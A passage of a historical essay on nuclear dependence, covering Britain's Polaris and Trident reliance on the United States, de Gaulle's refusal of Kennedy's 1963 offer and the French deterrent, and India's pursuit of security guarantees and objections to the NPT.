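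Macmillan had also assured Kennedy that a new missile deal would have absolutely no effect on Britain's application to join the Common Market. Within a month, President de Gaulle vetoed the application and rejected Kennedy's parallel offer to France.

### The price

The two governments signed the detailed contract in Washington on 6 April 1963. Under the Foreign Office's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), Britain paid the normal American contract price for missiles and equipment, with a share of overheads, plus 5 per cent towards American research and development spending after 1 January 1963. Polaris had been at sea since 1960, so American taxpayers had already paid for most of the development. Britain paid the full cost of any work that only it needed. It had to pay in dollars through a trust fund, which it topped up each quarter.

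The British missiles came off the American production lines and were built to the same standards. Britain could decide how many it wanted, and each country would share later improvements with the other. The United States would also give Britain the blueprints and manuals the Royal Navy needed to operate and repair the equipment. Britain could not pass any of this to a third country without American consent, which made it harder for Britain to cooperate later with other countries, including France.

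These were very good terms. *Beyond Skybolt*, Time's report on the Nassau deal, judged that no single Western European country, including Britain, could really afford an independent long-range missile force. France later built one at great expense. Britain's first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

### The multilateral force

At Nassau, Kennedy also got a promise that both governments would use their "best endeavors" to create a multilateral NATO nuclear force. In the version American officials preferred, crews of mixed nationality would operate the missiles and no country could withdraw its contribution. The force was meant mainly to satisfy Germany. George Ball, the US under secretary of state, argued at Nassau that nobody could keep Germany in an inferior position forever. Kennedy told the French ambassador that countries such as Germany needed the impression that they had a nuclear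 capability at their disposal, although he did not know who would command the force or decide to fire.

Under this attempted nonproliferation bargain, Germany would get a share in a joint force and build no bomb of its own. The British doubted that it would work. Lord Home, the foreign secretary, said it was impossible to have "fifteen fingers on the trigger", and Macmillan doubted that Germany would be content to supply one sailor in fifteen. Macmillan preferred a pool of national forces, which each government could take back in an emergency. *British–German Nuclear Cooperation*, from the London defence institute RUSI, gives the wish to preserve national control as one reason for British scepticism about such schemes.

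Kennedy appointed negotiators, but the allies never agreed on the force, and President Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964. Britain therefore kept its missiles without having to merge them into a common fleet.

### What Britain gave up

Britain kept its *rank*, because relying on American missiles did not stop it from joining the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state. It also kept *control* over firing them through the exception Macmillan had insisted on.

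Britain accepted *dependence* on the United States for missiles, and that dependence has deepened. At first the Royal Air Force still had British bombs that needed no American missile, but it retired the last of them, the WE177, in 1998. Since then, Britain has been able to deliver its own warheads only with Trident, the American missile that replaced Polaris in the 1990s.

*Permanence* is harder to judge. The Polaris contract has no expiry date or termination clause, and the two governments extended it to Trident in 1982. It does not stop Britain from building its own missile. Kennedy told the French ambassador so, adding that two such programmes at once would probably cost too much. Britain has therefore always been legally free to leave, but it has not designed a long-range nuclear missile for sixty years, so leaving would be slow and very expensive.

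### Is the deterrent independent?

British governments have always said that their nuclear deterrent is independent. In a Commons answer in February 2026, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, called it "completely operationally independent" because only the prime minister can authorise firing, even within a NATO operation (Westminster Brief, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). Outside analysts largely agree. Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) describes daily operations as entirely independent and accepts that a prime minister could launch without outside input.

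Critics point to the supply chain. The American company Lockheed Martin makes the missiles, which go back to the United States every few years for maintenance. According to UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent*, they come from a pool that Britain shares with the US Navy. Britain also buys American aeroshells to hold its warheads. Salisbury CND's *Nuclear Information Service* (2024), a notice from an anti-nuclear group, reports that the United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear weapon parts between 2020 and 2023.

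Dombey argues that Britain also depends on the United States for its warhead, since the current one, the Holbrook, closely follows the American W76. The US Navy wants a new warhead, the W93, in the mid-2030s, and he writes that Britain is replacing its own only to stay aligned with the United States. Ministers call the British replacement sovereign and are spending £15 billion on the programme. The designs are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the new warhead is British.

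In the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, Guo Xiaobing (郭 2026, *英国持续推进核力量建设*) describes the British force as British boats with American missiles and predicts that a serious split between London and Washington would expose its fragility. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but British critics cite the same facts.

Most of this dispute comes from using "independent" to mean both able to fire the missiles without American help and able to maintain them without it. If Washington cut off all help tomorrow, a British submarine on patrol could still fire. But the missiles would go without maintenance, parts would run short, and over some years the force would become unreliable. Britain could therefore act alone in a sudden crisis, which is enough to deter a Russian attack, but it could not defy Washington indefinitely.

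Britain has since accepted less control in a smaller nuclear role. It is buying 12 American F-35A aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs for NATO, but the bombs will stay under American custody and control, as the minister Lord Coaker confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026).

### No expiry date, and new doubts

Until 2024, the part of the Mutual Defence Agreement that covers transfers of material and equipment had an end date, which Britain and the United States usually extended by ten years at a time. On 25 July 2024 they signed an amendment removing it. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) prints the old and new wording for enriched uranium. The main difference is that the new text drops the deadline of 31 December 2024. The change took effect on 14 November, nine days after Donald Trump won a second term.

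The Ministry of Defence wanted certainty of supply, but peers noticed that Parliament would lose its regular review. Pitt-Rashid had called the amendments largely housekeeping, but agreed to stop using the word when peers questioned him. He also accepted that, on balance, the United States subsidises the British nuclear force, though he could not put a figure on it. When one peer asked whether officials tried to avoid making Britain look like a subordinate of the United States, Pitt-Rashid declined to discuss internal deliberations.

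Within months, veterans of the alliance were questioning the arrangement. David Manning, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Lords committee in 2025 that it was very hard to imagine how Britain would defend itself if Trump ended nuclear cooperation. George Robertson, a former NATO secretary-general, has called Britain's military dependence on the United States "no longer tenable".

In March 2026 Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, challenged the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to choose between leasing the next missiles on whatever terms the American president set and building them in Britain. Starmer replied that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it would work. The Liberal Democrats propose to maintain the existing missiles in Britain first, then have British ones ready when Trident needs replacing in 2042. The party's *Britain’s nuclear deterrent depends on Trump.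 It’s time to change that* puts the cost only at "billions over the next two decades".

Others, including Kwong (2026) in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship*, want to keep the American connection. Kwong warns Washington not to underestimate what it gets from Britain. Chatham House thinks reliance on the United States looks risky but sees no easy alternative. A British missile would be slow and expensive to develop, while a French one might not fit British submarines and would make Britain dependent on France instead.

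The government is hedging slightly against this dependence by working with France, though this cooperation does not replace any American part. Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces in July 2025, and their officials met again in London in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026).

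### Why Britain could accept it

The low price mattered because Britain had tried to build its own missile and given up. A rival in advanced AI could be offered a low price too, but one rich and capable enough to catch up needs a discount less than Britain did.

Macmillan's exception mattered more, because without it he would probably have gone home with nothing. A treaty with a rival could contain the same words, but Kennedy accepted them from Britain because he expected it to fire at the Soviet Union if it ever fired at anyone. No president would sell missiles to a government that might decide its supreme national interests required using them against the United States.

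The alliance also made the dependence safe for Britain. Both countries feared Moscow, so an American president had little reason to disable a British force aimed at it. The two countries had built the first bomb together and had shared intercepted communications since the war. Macmillan could therefore treat it as a bad decision by a friend when the Americans cancelled Skybolt. Mao had much less reason to take such a charitable view when Khrushchev withheld the sample bomb in 1959.

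The recent British debate suggests that Britain's acceptance of dependence relied heavily on that trust. Its supply arrangements changed little between 2014 and 2026, and the 2024 amendment made them more secure on paper. But as confidence in the American president fell, some British politicians began to see danger in an arrangement that most had accepted for decades. A state supplied by its rival would have that worry from the start, and would also have to wonder whether the rival wanted it to fail.

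## France refuses the offer Britain took, 1958–1975

On 14 January 1963, less than four weeks after Macmillan secured Polaris at Nassau, President Charles de Gaulle turned down a similar offer at a press conference. France is the closest comparison to Britain because both were American allies with shrinking empires and bombs of their own. But the missile was less useful to France, which lacked Britain's hydrogen bomb and access to American warhead data.

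### The bomb before de Gaulle

De Gaulle founded France's Atomic Energy Commission in 1945, and the French think tank IRIS (2026) describes its purpose as implicitly military from the start. But he left office a few months later, and other politicians decided to build the bomb. IRIS attributes that decision to Pierre Mendès France's government in 1954. *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Kohler)*, a US review from January 1961, cites a French white paper that dates the basic decisions to 1955 and 1956. The Mirage IV, the bomber that would carry the weapon, dates from 1957, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

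These governments already resented France's position. They refused to let the United States station nuclear warheads in France, to press it into sharing nuclear information. Kohler thought they also disliked a statement of October 1957 in which Eisenhower and Macmillan called their nuclear weapons a trust for the defence of the free world. In 1954 de Gaulle, then in retirement, had complained that without atomic arms French forces sank to "the rank of auxiliaries".

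France made its basic decisions about the bomb before 1957, when the Soviet Union first had a missile that could reach America. De Gaulle later justified the bomb mainly by pointing to such missiles, but the earlier motives were more mixed. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas writes in La Vie des idées (2023) that Britain and France wanted the bomb partly for imperial prestige. They also doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack on Europe.

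### A directorate of three

De Gaulle returned to power in June 1958. In September he sent Eisenhower and Macmillan a memorandum, which appears in *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958). He cited that summer's crises in the Middle East and the Taiwan Strait, and complained that the Western allies shared the risks of war but not the decisions, which was much the same complaint Khrushchev had about Mao over Taiwan.

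De Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France form an organisation to take joint decisions on world security. It would also draw up strategic plans, including plans for using nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. Regional commands for the Arctic, Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Ocean would come under it. France would not develop its part in NATO any further until the allies agreed. The plan became known as the directorate, although *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967) points out that de Gaulle did not use the word.

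De Gaulle was asking for higher rank and some control over weapons that France did not own. In an early *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, he also made American nuclear stockpiles in France conditional on an agreement about who could launch an atomic war for the West.

Washington would not give France a veto over American weapons. It also feared that a three-power body would offend Germany, Italy and the smaller allies. The 1959 *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* called the United States "unwilling or unable" to meet the French requests in full. Washington instead offered informal talks, which covered the Far East and Africa and then gradually stopped. Kohler suspected that the French wrongly believed Britain already had the veto they wanted.

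Both sides then slightly reduced their military cooperation. France withdrew its Mediterranean fleet from the forces it had earmarked for NATO command in wartime. The United States moved nine air squadrons out of France so that it could arm them with nuclear weapons elsewhere.

De Gaulle did not object to inequality among allies, but he wanted France in the top group. According to a US State Department record of his 1961 talks with Kennedy, he remarked that Europe's smaller countries "count for very little". He also thought that a German bomb would do far more harm than good, and he was content for Germany to stay outside the top group.

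At those talks Kennedy granted part of the old request by promising to consult France before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, unless an attack was so imminent that it threatened American survival. Eisenhower had given Britain the same promise. De Gaulle welcomed Kennedy's promise, but it offered only consultation, and France by then had its own bomb.

France tested its first device over the Sahara in February 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017), American secrecy left France little choice but to run an independent programme. The United States also would not supply enriched uranium for a hydrogen bomb, so France had to build its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, which delayed the weapon by years.

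### Kennedy's offer

Kennedy sent de Gaulle his proposal straight after Nassau and discussed it over lunch with the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, on 29 December 1962. Alphand reported two days later that France would get the same exception for national emergencies as Britain and the same freedom to build other nuclear forces. Its submarines would have entirely French crews.

Kennedy presented this as an opening for discussion. He acknowledged that France was behind Britain and that nobody knew when French industry could produce a thermonuclear warhead to fit Polaris. Alphand sensed that the United States, which had always refused to help France with nuclear weapons, might now change its position.

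TIME's *France* reported that a French warhead weighed about 700 kilograms, twice what a Polaris missile could carry, and that France would also need help designing submarines. American officials called the terms offered to France "similar" to Britain's because identical terms would have required drastic changes in American law.

De Gaulle first replied that the proposal was interesting and important but needed close study. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, went to tell him there was ample room for negotiation. Before the January press conference, TIME reported that de Gaulle had privately rejected the missiles.

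### The practical objection

According to the historian Rolf Steininger's *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, the information minister had promised journalists a shock. That afternoon, de Gaulle rejected British membership of the Common Market, the multilateral nuclear force and Polaris. Many published extracts contain only his remarks on Europe, but *Political union of Europe*, von Merkatz's 1964 report for the Western European Union's assembly, also includes much of what he said about nuclear weapons.

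De Gaulle said buying Polaris would be no use to France, which had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm them. By the time it had both, he said, it would probably have developed its own missiles. As he predicted, France's first missile submarine carried French missiles when it went on patrol in January 1972, about four years after Britain's first Polaris submarine did.

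But this objection is unlikely to have been decisive, because American help could have removed it. De Gaulle told the journalists that the United States had never offered France such help and that France had never asked for it. By the summer of 1963, according to TIME's *Cold War*, American officials were willing to pass on nuclear know-how if France would accept some form of multilateral deterrent, but de Gaulle showed no interest.

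That December, Bohlen concluded in *Memorandum From the Ambassador to France (Bohlen) to Secretary of State Rusk* that no conceivable American offer on atomic matters would significantly change French policy. He left open whether an early agreement to share atomic secrets might have done so. This is a large exception because it covers the whole period before de Gaulle publicly committed himself.

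### Would America risk its cities?

De Gaulle's main argument was that Europe could no longer be sure of the American guarantee. While only the United States had nuclear weapons, he said, its threat to use them made an invasion of Europe very unlikely. Once the Soviets could destroy American cities, nobody could say whether, when or how far the United States would use its weapons to defend Europe. He thought the Cuban missile crisis, three months earlier, had shown that Americans would put their own defence first.

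He had told Kennedy the same thing in 1961, saying he expected the United States to use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. Kennedy answered that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for America, and that American troops were there so that any attack on the allies would automatically be an attack on the United States. De Gaulle politely said he believed him, but that in Kennedy's place he himself would not know when he would fire.

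De Gaulle was right that the guarantee was uncertain, but even an uncertain guarantee can deter. A Soviet leader planning an invasion would have had to fight through American troops and bet that the president was bluffing. De Gaulle accepted some of this. In *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*, the radio reporter Yves Courrière (1963) recorded him calling American nuclear weapons the essential guarantee of world peace, a line missing from the English extracts. Bohlen was sure that de Gaulle did not want American forces to leave Europe.

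Kennedy also asked why Germany should trust a French guarantee if France could not trust an American one. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic. This was a fair reply, but in making it he conceded that some guarantees are more believable than others, and so that an American one might be good enough.

De Gaulle made a better argument in his *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* of November 1959. A French nuclear force would take many years to build, and nobody could predict American policy that far ahead. The United States had joined the First World War only in 1917, and the Second after Germany had occupied France for eighteen months. Kennedy could not really answer this, because his assurances did not bind his successors.

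American strategists also made the doubts more plausible. From the spring of 1961 they spoke of a "pause", in which NATO would fight with conventional forces before turning to nuclear weapons. Kennedy said he only wanted better control over weapons that were scattered among small units. Bohlen thought the pause had done more than anything else to help de Gaulle spread his theory.

### Could France take its missiles back?

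De Gaulle acknowledged that France, like Britain, would keep a right to withdraw its forces from the multilateral force in an emergency, but he asked how it could do so in practice once a nuclear war had begun. He argued that the force would need so many interlocking links and foreign controls that suddenly removing one part might paralyse the rest just when it had to act.

This was a strong objection to ships with mixed crews, since France could not have sailed one on its own with only its share of the crew. It was much weaker against the submarines Kennedy had described to Alphand, which French crews could operate on their own in an emergency. De Gaulle presumably knew of Alphand's report, which had reached Paris two weeks earlier. Either he did not believe Kennedy or he chose to attack the worse part of the offer, the mixed-crew ships.

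He could have said more about the danger of depending on American supplies, since Kennedy had just cancelled Skybolt and a later president might stop servicing Polaris.

### How small a force can deter?

French strategists also had to explain why the Soviet Union would fear a force much smaller than its own. The retired general Pierre Gallois, the theory's chief architect, argued that a deterrent need only be in proportion to the value of what it protects. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's example from about 1964, Moscow might accept twenty million deaths to destroy the United States, but not to destroy France. Gallois thought that if Hungary had been able to inflict damage equal to three Hiroshimas in 1956, the Soviet Union would probably have negotiated rather than invade.

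Under the theory, France had to aim at cities because it could not hope to destroy Soviet missiles on the ground. De Gaulle said openly that his force would be able to kill millions of people in seconds. The magazine expressed credibility as military means multiplied by the will to resist, so the force would deter nobody if either were zero.

France's first nuclear force was weak. It consisted of Mirage IV bombers carrying plutonium bombs of about sixty kilotons. To retaliate, the bombers had to survive a surprise attack on their bases and then get through Soviet air defences, which Britain already expected its own bombers to find difficult. Pelopidas and Philippe (2021), in *Unfit for purpose*, conclude that these first forces lacked technical credibility and that several French officials, as well as allies and adversaries, knew it. In *La Vie des idées*, Pelopidas writes that French forces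 gained some credibility in 1979 at the earliest. The bombers went on alert in 1964, so for about fifteen years the strategy may have depended on the Soviets being unwilling to test it.

France's willingness to use its nuclear weapons was also doubtful. A French president who destroyed Moscow would have expected the Soviets to destroy France in return, so the threat was believable only if France was about to be lost anyway. That made it more credible than an American threat on France's behalf, but it was little use against a limited attack or for defending Germany.

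Supporters of the French force also replied that anyone who attacked France would risk American intervention. This probably made the force more frightening, but it also meant that France still relied on the American protection that de Gaulle called uncertain. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations feared that the spread of nuclear weapons could draw the United States into a nuclear war, as the French analyst Bruno Tertrais explains in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*.

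### The veto on Britain

De Gaulle spent most of the press conference on the Common Market. He argued that Britain's cheap food imports and Commonwealth ties did not fit the rules the six members had agreed. He also warned that a larger community would become "a colossal Atlantic community under American dependence and direction". The Brussels negotiations collapsed on 29 January.

The British files that Steininger uses make it doubtful that the Polaris deal at Nassau kept Britain out of the European Economic Community, though French officials later cited Nassau as proof that Britain was two-faced. Edward Heath, the chief British negotiator, told the cabinet on 1 October 1962 that de Gaulle had no intention of being helpful. The British ambassador in Paris came to think a veto possible because of what de Gaulle told Macmillan at Rambouillet on 15 and 16 December, just before Nassau.

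At Rambouillet, Macmillan described his missile problem but did not propose nuclear cooperation with France. We do not know whether a proposal would have changed de Gaulle's mind about British entry to the European Economic Community. Macmillan thought afterwards that de Gaulle simply preferred a community in which France dominated the other five members. If Macmillan was right, Nassau gave de Gaulle a good argument for a veto he already wanted to cast.

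### Out of NATO's command, and outside the treaty

In March 1966 de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's integrated military command, and he told allied forces to leave the country. France stayed in the alliance. Bohlen had counted about 35,000 American troops and 180 installations in France in 1963 and had seen no concerted attempt to push them out.

De Gaulle held that the foreign forces in France limited French sovereignty. The American reply, excerpted in Theatrum Belli's *Le Général de Gaulle retire la France du commandement intégré de l'OTAN*, called their presence "a wise and far-seeing exercise of French sovereignty". This was a good legal answer because France had invited the troops and could ask them to leave. But de Gaulle, like Mao in 1958, cared more about who commanded forces on his country's territory in peacetime.

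Leaving was fairly safe for France because American troops remained in West Germany, between France and the Soviet army. France still benefited from much of the protection it had declined to help organise. In 1974, however, it offered 100 million dollars to settle the American claim for the move, and President Gerald Ford accepted.

France took a similar position on the NPT. In June 1968 its delegate told the UN General Assembly that France would not sign but would behave exactly like the states that did. French officials complained that the treaty did nothing to disarm the countries that already had nuclear weapons. They were not objecting to a lower rank, since France would have joined as a nuclear-weapon state.

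France gave up very little by making the promise, since de Gaulle had already told Kennedy in 1961 that France would never give its nuclear weapons to anyone. He also disliked agreements that Washington and Moscow worked out between them. In 1963 he had refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty and said that France would not join an East–West non-aggression pact arranged "above her head".

### Prestige and strategy

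If de Gaulle had cared only about security, he should at least have explored Kennedy's offer. Submarines are much harder to destroy than bombers on an airfield, and American help would probably have put French submarines to sea sooner. He chose instead to spend years with a weak and expensive force. His first five-year plan cost $1.3 billion, according to another TIME report, *France*, and met hostility in parliament, where critics pointed out that West Germany might get Polaris through NATO for free.

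De Gaulle's request for a directorate is further evidence that he wanted rank, since he based it partly on French responsibilities in Africa, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific. Pelopidas and Philippe go further and argue that early French nuclear policy fits neither a precise grand design nor the requirements of strategic rationality.

De Gaulle also had a strategic reason for independence. He expected that American policy might change over the coming decades, and a missile that needed American parts would be poor protection if it did. In May 1962 he said that a national force would give France its own part in its destiny, whatever happened, though he still called the alliance necessary (*Press Conferences Charles de Gaulle*).

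De Gaulle also had a domestic reason. A few weeks before he met Kennedy in 1961, several generals revolted against his government over Algeria. He told Kennedy that French officers had become used to international command and no longer felt answerable to Paris, and that the French people would not obey a state that did not defend them. He admitted that NATO had not directly caused the revolt, and he was probably exaggerating its part. But he had just survived a military rebellion, so he had good reason to want both the army and the bomb under his own command.

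Doubts about American protection are enough to explain why France wanted a bomb, but they do not fully explain why de Gaulle refused even to find out how independent a French Polaris force could be. His dislike of foreign control and of a junior place in the alliance seems to have mattered more in that decision.

### American help in the 1970s

De Gaulle resigned in 1969, and the United States soon began secretly helping the French nuclear force. Tertrais dates Richard Nixon's decision to 1970. Nixon could not stop the French programme, so he decided to support it, both to strengthen the West against the Soviet Union and to learn more about French forces.

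The Americans helped the French with ballistic missiles and re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. They probably also told them about Moscow's missile defences. To stay within American law, they used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track.

In June 1973 Nixon offered President Georges Pompidou nuclear assistance with no "political price", according to the US State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. France would not have to rejoin NATO's command or put its missiles in the kind of common force Kennedy had wanted. The terms were much better than those de Gaulle had refused, and Pompidou agreed to send experts to Washington.

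Nixon's officials tried to get something in return for the help. In March 1974, after a dispute with France at an energy conference, the Pentagon planned to slow the existing programmes and hold off on new ones. When Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, discussed resuming cooperation in February 1975, he wanted to "dribble this out" so that the United States appeared forthcoming but kept "control and leverage". President Ford authorised more missile help that year, but by August the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was complaining that the talks were very slow. Kissinger admitted there had been foot-dragging.

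This gave the United States less power over France than it had over Britain, which could not have maintained Polaris without American support. According to a 1974 Pentagon paper, French leaders did not consider the help with nuclear safety particularly valuable. France already had its own missiles at sea, so the Americans could delay improvements to the French force but could not shut it down.

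## India refuses the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1964–1974

When the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, China and France already had nuclear weapons and lost little by staying out. India had reactors, a plutonium plant and capable physicists, but it had not exploded a device before the treaty's cut-off date of January 1967, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. China, which had beaten India in a border war in 1962, could join as a nuclear-weapon state whenever it chose.

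Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, had kept the country out of both Cold War blocs, but during the 1962 war with China he asked the United States for combat aircraft with American crews. An American carrier was on its way to the Bay of Bengal when the fighting stopped, according to Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001), which draws on declassified American records. In July 1963 the United States also agreed to consult India if China attacked again. India had therefore found that it could get American help against China without joining an alliance.

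China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, estimated that India could build one in 18 months, and about a month after the test he started research on underground explosions. In December the American embassy heard in confidence that the cabinet had let him begin the first stages of work on a bomb. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had become prime minister after Nehru died in May, kept the official policy of not making one. Instead, he asked Britain whether the nuclear powers might guarantee the security of countries without nuclear weapons.

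Indian officials worried about domestic demand for a bomb. One file in the Wilson Center Digital Archive advises against a parliamentary discussion, because some members might call for nuclear weapons and Pakistan would use their speeches to malign India.

### A guarantee from both superpowers

Within days of the Chinese test, President Lyndon Johnson promised countries that did not seek nuclear weapons strong support against nuclear blackmail. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed with giving such general assurances, according to a US State Department record. Chester Bowles, the ambassador in New Delhi, had already suggested a quiet understanding that would protect India much as the United States protected Japan. But India's ambassador in Washington, B.K. Nehru, said that non-alignment ruled out a firm defence agreement.

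A guarantee from both superpowers might have solved this problem, because India would not have had to choose between them. An Indian official who worked on the idea with Vikram Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, gave two more arguments for it in an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH. If Washington and Moscow had both promised to help, neither would hold back for fear that the other would join the opposite side. Countries would also gain less from building a bomb if they could not use it to threaten a neighbour.

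Indira Gandhi, who became prime minister in January 1966, soon had reason to be wary of relying on Washington. During that year's drought and food shortages, Johnson released American wheat to India one month at a time. He wanted India to reform its economy, but many Indians suspected that he was also punishing Gandhi for criticising the war in Vietnam.

In April 1967 she sent her secretary, L.K. Jha, to Moscow, Paris, Washington and London. P.N. Haksar, who soon replaced Jha as her closest adviser, described the mission in notes for a parliamentary answer, *Draft Reply to Starred Question No. 341 on L.K. Jha* (1967). According to Haksar, Jha went to discuss the security of countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor allies. India hoped to make nuclear attacks on such countries unlawful, as a treaty had already done for poison gas. Haksar added that India had not offered to sign the NPT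 in return.

A top-secret note of 2 May by Jha (1967), in *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'*, sets out the guarantee India wanted. It had to cover nuclear threats as well as attacks, and at least the United States and the Soviet Union had to give it. They would begin to act as soon as a threat developed. If an attack came, they would respond at once under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, and consult the Security Council afterwards. These commitments would apply regardless of who was right in the underlying dispute.

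India was asking a lot of the superpowers. It wanted both to risk war for any country without nuclear weapons, and it offered them nothing definite in return. Khrushchev had been furious when Mao risked a war over Taiwan without telling him, even though Mao was an ally. Even the NATO treaty lets each member decide what action to take when another is attacked.

The Soviets gave India two drafts of a declaration. The second met India's demand for action before the Security Council had finished debating, but its wording was evasive. It said the permanent members with nuclear weapons "will have to act immediately", whereas Jha wanted a plain promise that the Soviet Union would act. Unlike the first draft, it also mentioned the NPT. Jha offered a text of his own, although Frontline writes that India never offered one. On what he called a purely personal basis, he drafted a declaration under which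 the United States would "counter and nullify" a nuclear threat, and India's ambassador in Moscow gave the Soviets a copy. They rejected it without explaining why.

Even so, *Soviet Policy on Nonproliferation Moves in Two Directions*, a paper of 21 April by the State Department's intelligence chief (Hughes, 1967), called the Soviets "relatively forthcoming" to India on guarantees. The Americans were more reluctant. Johnson told Jha that the Soviet draft was very interesting, but he promised nothing. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, feared that the draft would prevent the United States from using nuclear weapons first against North Korea or North Vietnam. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wanted to avoid anything that needed fresh approval from the Senate.

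Jha wrote that if the only danger were a Chinese attack on India in the near future, both superpowers would take the strongest possible action "guarantee or no guarantee". But they could not promise as much to every country at any time, so a general guarantee would have to be much weaker. He also thought that even the most categorical legal promise could fail, because a government that did not want to keep it would find an excuse.

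### Sarabhai and McNamara

Sarabhai joined Jha in Washington, and on 18 April they met McNamara. According to the minutes printed in Frontline, the Indians said they had come to explain why they needed security assurances. They called the NPT "not saleable" in India and said they hoped nobody would mistake their resistance for a secret wish to build a bomb. McNamara said he accepted this.

Sarabhai then said that India was reluctant to give up the option of building a bomb unless disarmament was the next step. He saw no sign that either superpower meant to slow the growth of its arsenal. He added that one-sided inspection would worsen an existing imbalance of power. He compared the situation to a Greek tragedy, in which the actors are drawn towards a fate they are trying to avoid.

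Jha named two obstacles to signing. India faced a danger from China, and the treaty seemed to threaten the confidence and prestige India drew from its nuclear technology. McNamara answered that the treaty discriminated only over peaceful nuclear explosions and would not stop India from building power stations. Jha replied that non-nuclear states would have to open their civilian plants to inspectors while the nuclear powers would not.

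In one meeting, the two envoys objected to the treaty's inequality and said they did not want to lose the option of a bomb. Historians have argued about these two explanations since. Sarabhai treated them as compatible, offering to give up the option if the nuclear powers also gave something up.

### What the Security Council promised

The talks on a guarantee faded during the summer of 1967. In June the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Rusk that he wanted any guarantee tied to the NPT. Rusk preferred a Security Council resolution because a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

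A year later, on 19 June 1968, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 255 (1968)* by ten votes to none, with India, Pakistan, France, Brazil and Algeria abstaining. The resolution recognises that if a state used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against one that had none, the Council's nuclear members "would have to act immediately" under the Charter. It also welcomes the intention of "certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance. These were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and they intended to assist only countries that had joined the NPT.

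India had asked for an automatic response and for protection that did not depend on signing, but it got neither. The UN Charter already obliged the Security Council to deal with aggression, and any permanent member could veto the Council's action. In 1971 Communist China took over China's seat and its veto, so the country India feared most could have blocked the Council from acting to protect India.

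### The public case against the treaty

India helped set the standard by which it judged the treaty. In 1965 it and seven other non-aligned states proposed five principles for a nonproliferation agreement, and the UN General Assembly adopted them. Two of these principles were that the treaty should contain an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and that it should be a step towards disarmament.

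By 1968 India had four main objections to the treaty. It did not stop "vertical proliferation", the growth of existing arsenals, and it had no firm link to disarmament. It would also hamper peaceful nuclear technology in non-nuclear states, and it imposed inspection only on those states.

Canada, which was helping India to build reactors, tried to answer these points. Its high commissioner, James George, took Gandhi a memorandum on 5 April 1968, which the US State Department reproduced in *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968). The Canadians argued that a treaty tied to specific disarmament measures would never be finished, and that modest steps were better than none. They added that members could press the nuclear powers at review conferences and could withdraw. Canada was a large nuclear exporter that had no bomb, and it did not expect inspection to harm its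 industry.

These were sensible arguments, but Canada bordered the United States, while India bordered China. Gandhi told George that the treaty merely consolidated the position of the nuclear haves and have-nots, and that India would gain nothing by signing. She thought the superpowers really wanted to bind West Germany and should be satisfied once it signed. George came away discouraged and thought she understood the treaty poorly, though three weeks earlier the Canadians had been fairly sure India would eventually sign.

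### Peaceful explosions

The dispute over technology was mostly about peaceful nuclear explosions. The NPT promises non-nuclear states the benefits of these explosions but allows only nuclear powers to carry them out. India wanted to carry out its own, and its delegates called the arrangement "atomic apartheid" and a commercial "super-monopoly".

India's complaint about dependence had some force, because a nuclear power could decide whom to help and on what terms. Sweden was worried enough about this to propose putting peaceful nuclear explosion services under international control. But the United States and the Soviet Union held that any state able to make explosives for digging harbours could also make bombs, so an exception for peaceful explosives would have defeated the purpose of the treaty.

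Indian negotiators answered in public that the intention behind an explosion made it peaceful or military. Azim Husain, India's representative in the Geneva talks, had to make this argument himself, but in a top-secret note of 11 April 1968 he told Gandhi that the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable" (Husain, 1968, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*).

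### The papers of April 1968

Husain wrote the note to get instructions for the coming General Assembly debate. He assumed that India would not sign and assessed how well each of its four public objections would stand up.

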